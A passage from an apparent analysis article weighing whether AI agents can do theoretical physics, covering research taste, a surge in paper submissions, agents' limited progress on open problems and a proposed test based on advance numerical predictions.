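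AI can already suggest methods as well as carry them out. Sky News Arabia reports that it suggested another way for the physicist Nathaniel Craig to handle quantities that become infinite in some calculations. Jim Halverson of Northeastern University expects physicists to build "intellectual skyscrapers" with AI's help, according to Bigganchinta. He advises an AI start-up called Physical Superintelligence, so he has an interest in the company's success.

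Sceptics reply that a correct calculation does not make a theory true. A mathematician can settle a question with a proof, which a computer can check line by line. But physicists often have several consistent theories that fit the same data, and they need a new measurement to choose between them. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about quantum field theories, the kind that describe particles and forces. Such a proof can strengthen a theory's mathematical basis, but it cannot show that the theory describes nature.

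The need for experiments is a weaker objection than it seems, because human theorists also have to wait for data. Experiments will limit how fast AI can establish new theories, but that does not mean AI will be worse than people at inventing them.

The argument about taste, meaning a sense of which questions are worth asking, is more specific to AI. Chandra and colleagues found that agents asked for new problems concentrated on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. The agents were also bad at replacing a problem that proved too hard with an easier but equally interesting one. In Contropiano's *Come l'IA sta rimodellando la scoperta in matematica e fisica* (2026), researchers at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences likewise describe choosing the question as one of the most distinctly human parts of research.

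Without taste, faster calculation may just produce more papers. Submissions to the main online archive for theoretical high-energy physics rose by about 30 percent in the first ten months of 2026, compared with at most 8 percent in any year of the previous two decades. In one trial described by Sky News Arabia, ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic together and drafted a paper within hours, but people needed weeks to check it. *Some Notes on AI*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, says that fundamental physics has been stuck for a long time and that much of its research consists of increasingly irrelevant calculations, which AI agents will probably soon do better than theorists.

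The evidence about taste is thin. Chandra and colleagues say their remarks rest on experience and conversations, and that they cannot put numbers on them. People may learn taste by calculating. Karch told Understanding AI that students who work through enough problems eventually pick up the concepts behind them. If taste develops this way, training on many problems might give a model some of the same judgement, although nobody has shown that it does.

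Sous's own group has produced better evidence for his doubt. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of agents that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents made much less progress in physics and did not fully solve any of the problems. The team does not list the problems or the number of attempts, so its choice of problems may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is what one would expect if the main difficulty in physics is deciding what to calculate. Sous himself says only that it is "not clear yet" whether AI can carry out research from start to finish. That seems right for late 2026, but recent progress has been so fast that current limits are a poor basis for predicting what AI will be unable to do in a few years.

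A theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models proposes a good test in Science 2.0. An AI would have to publish a numerical prediction about a new phenomenon, with its uncertainty, before anyone had collected the data, and independent experiments would then check it. Explaining a known result is less convincing, because the answer may have been in the model's training data, or its developers may have tried many theories and published only the one that fitted. Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, but it also predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers tested during a 1919 eclipse. The Tokyo experiment does not meet this standard, because the agents' theorem follows from established quantum mechanics.
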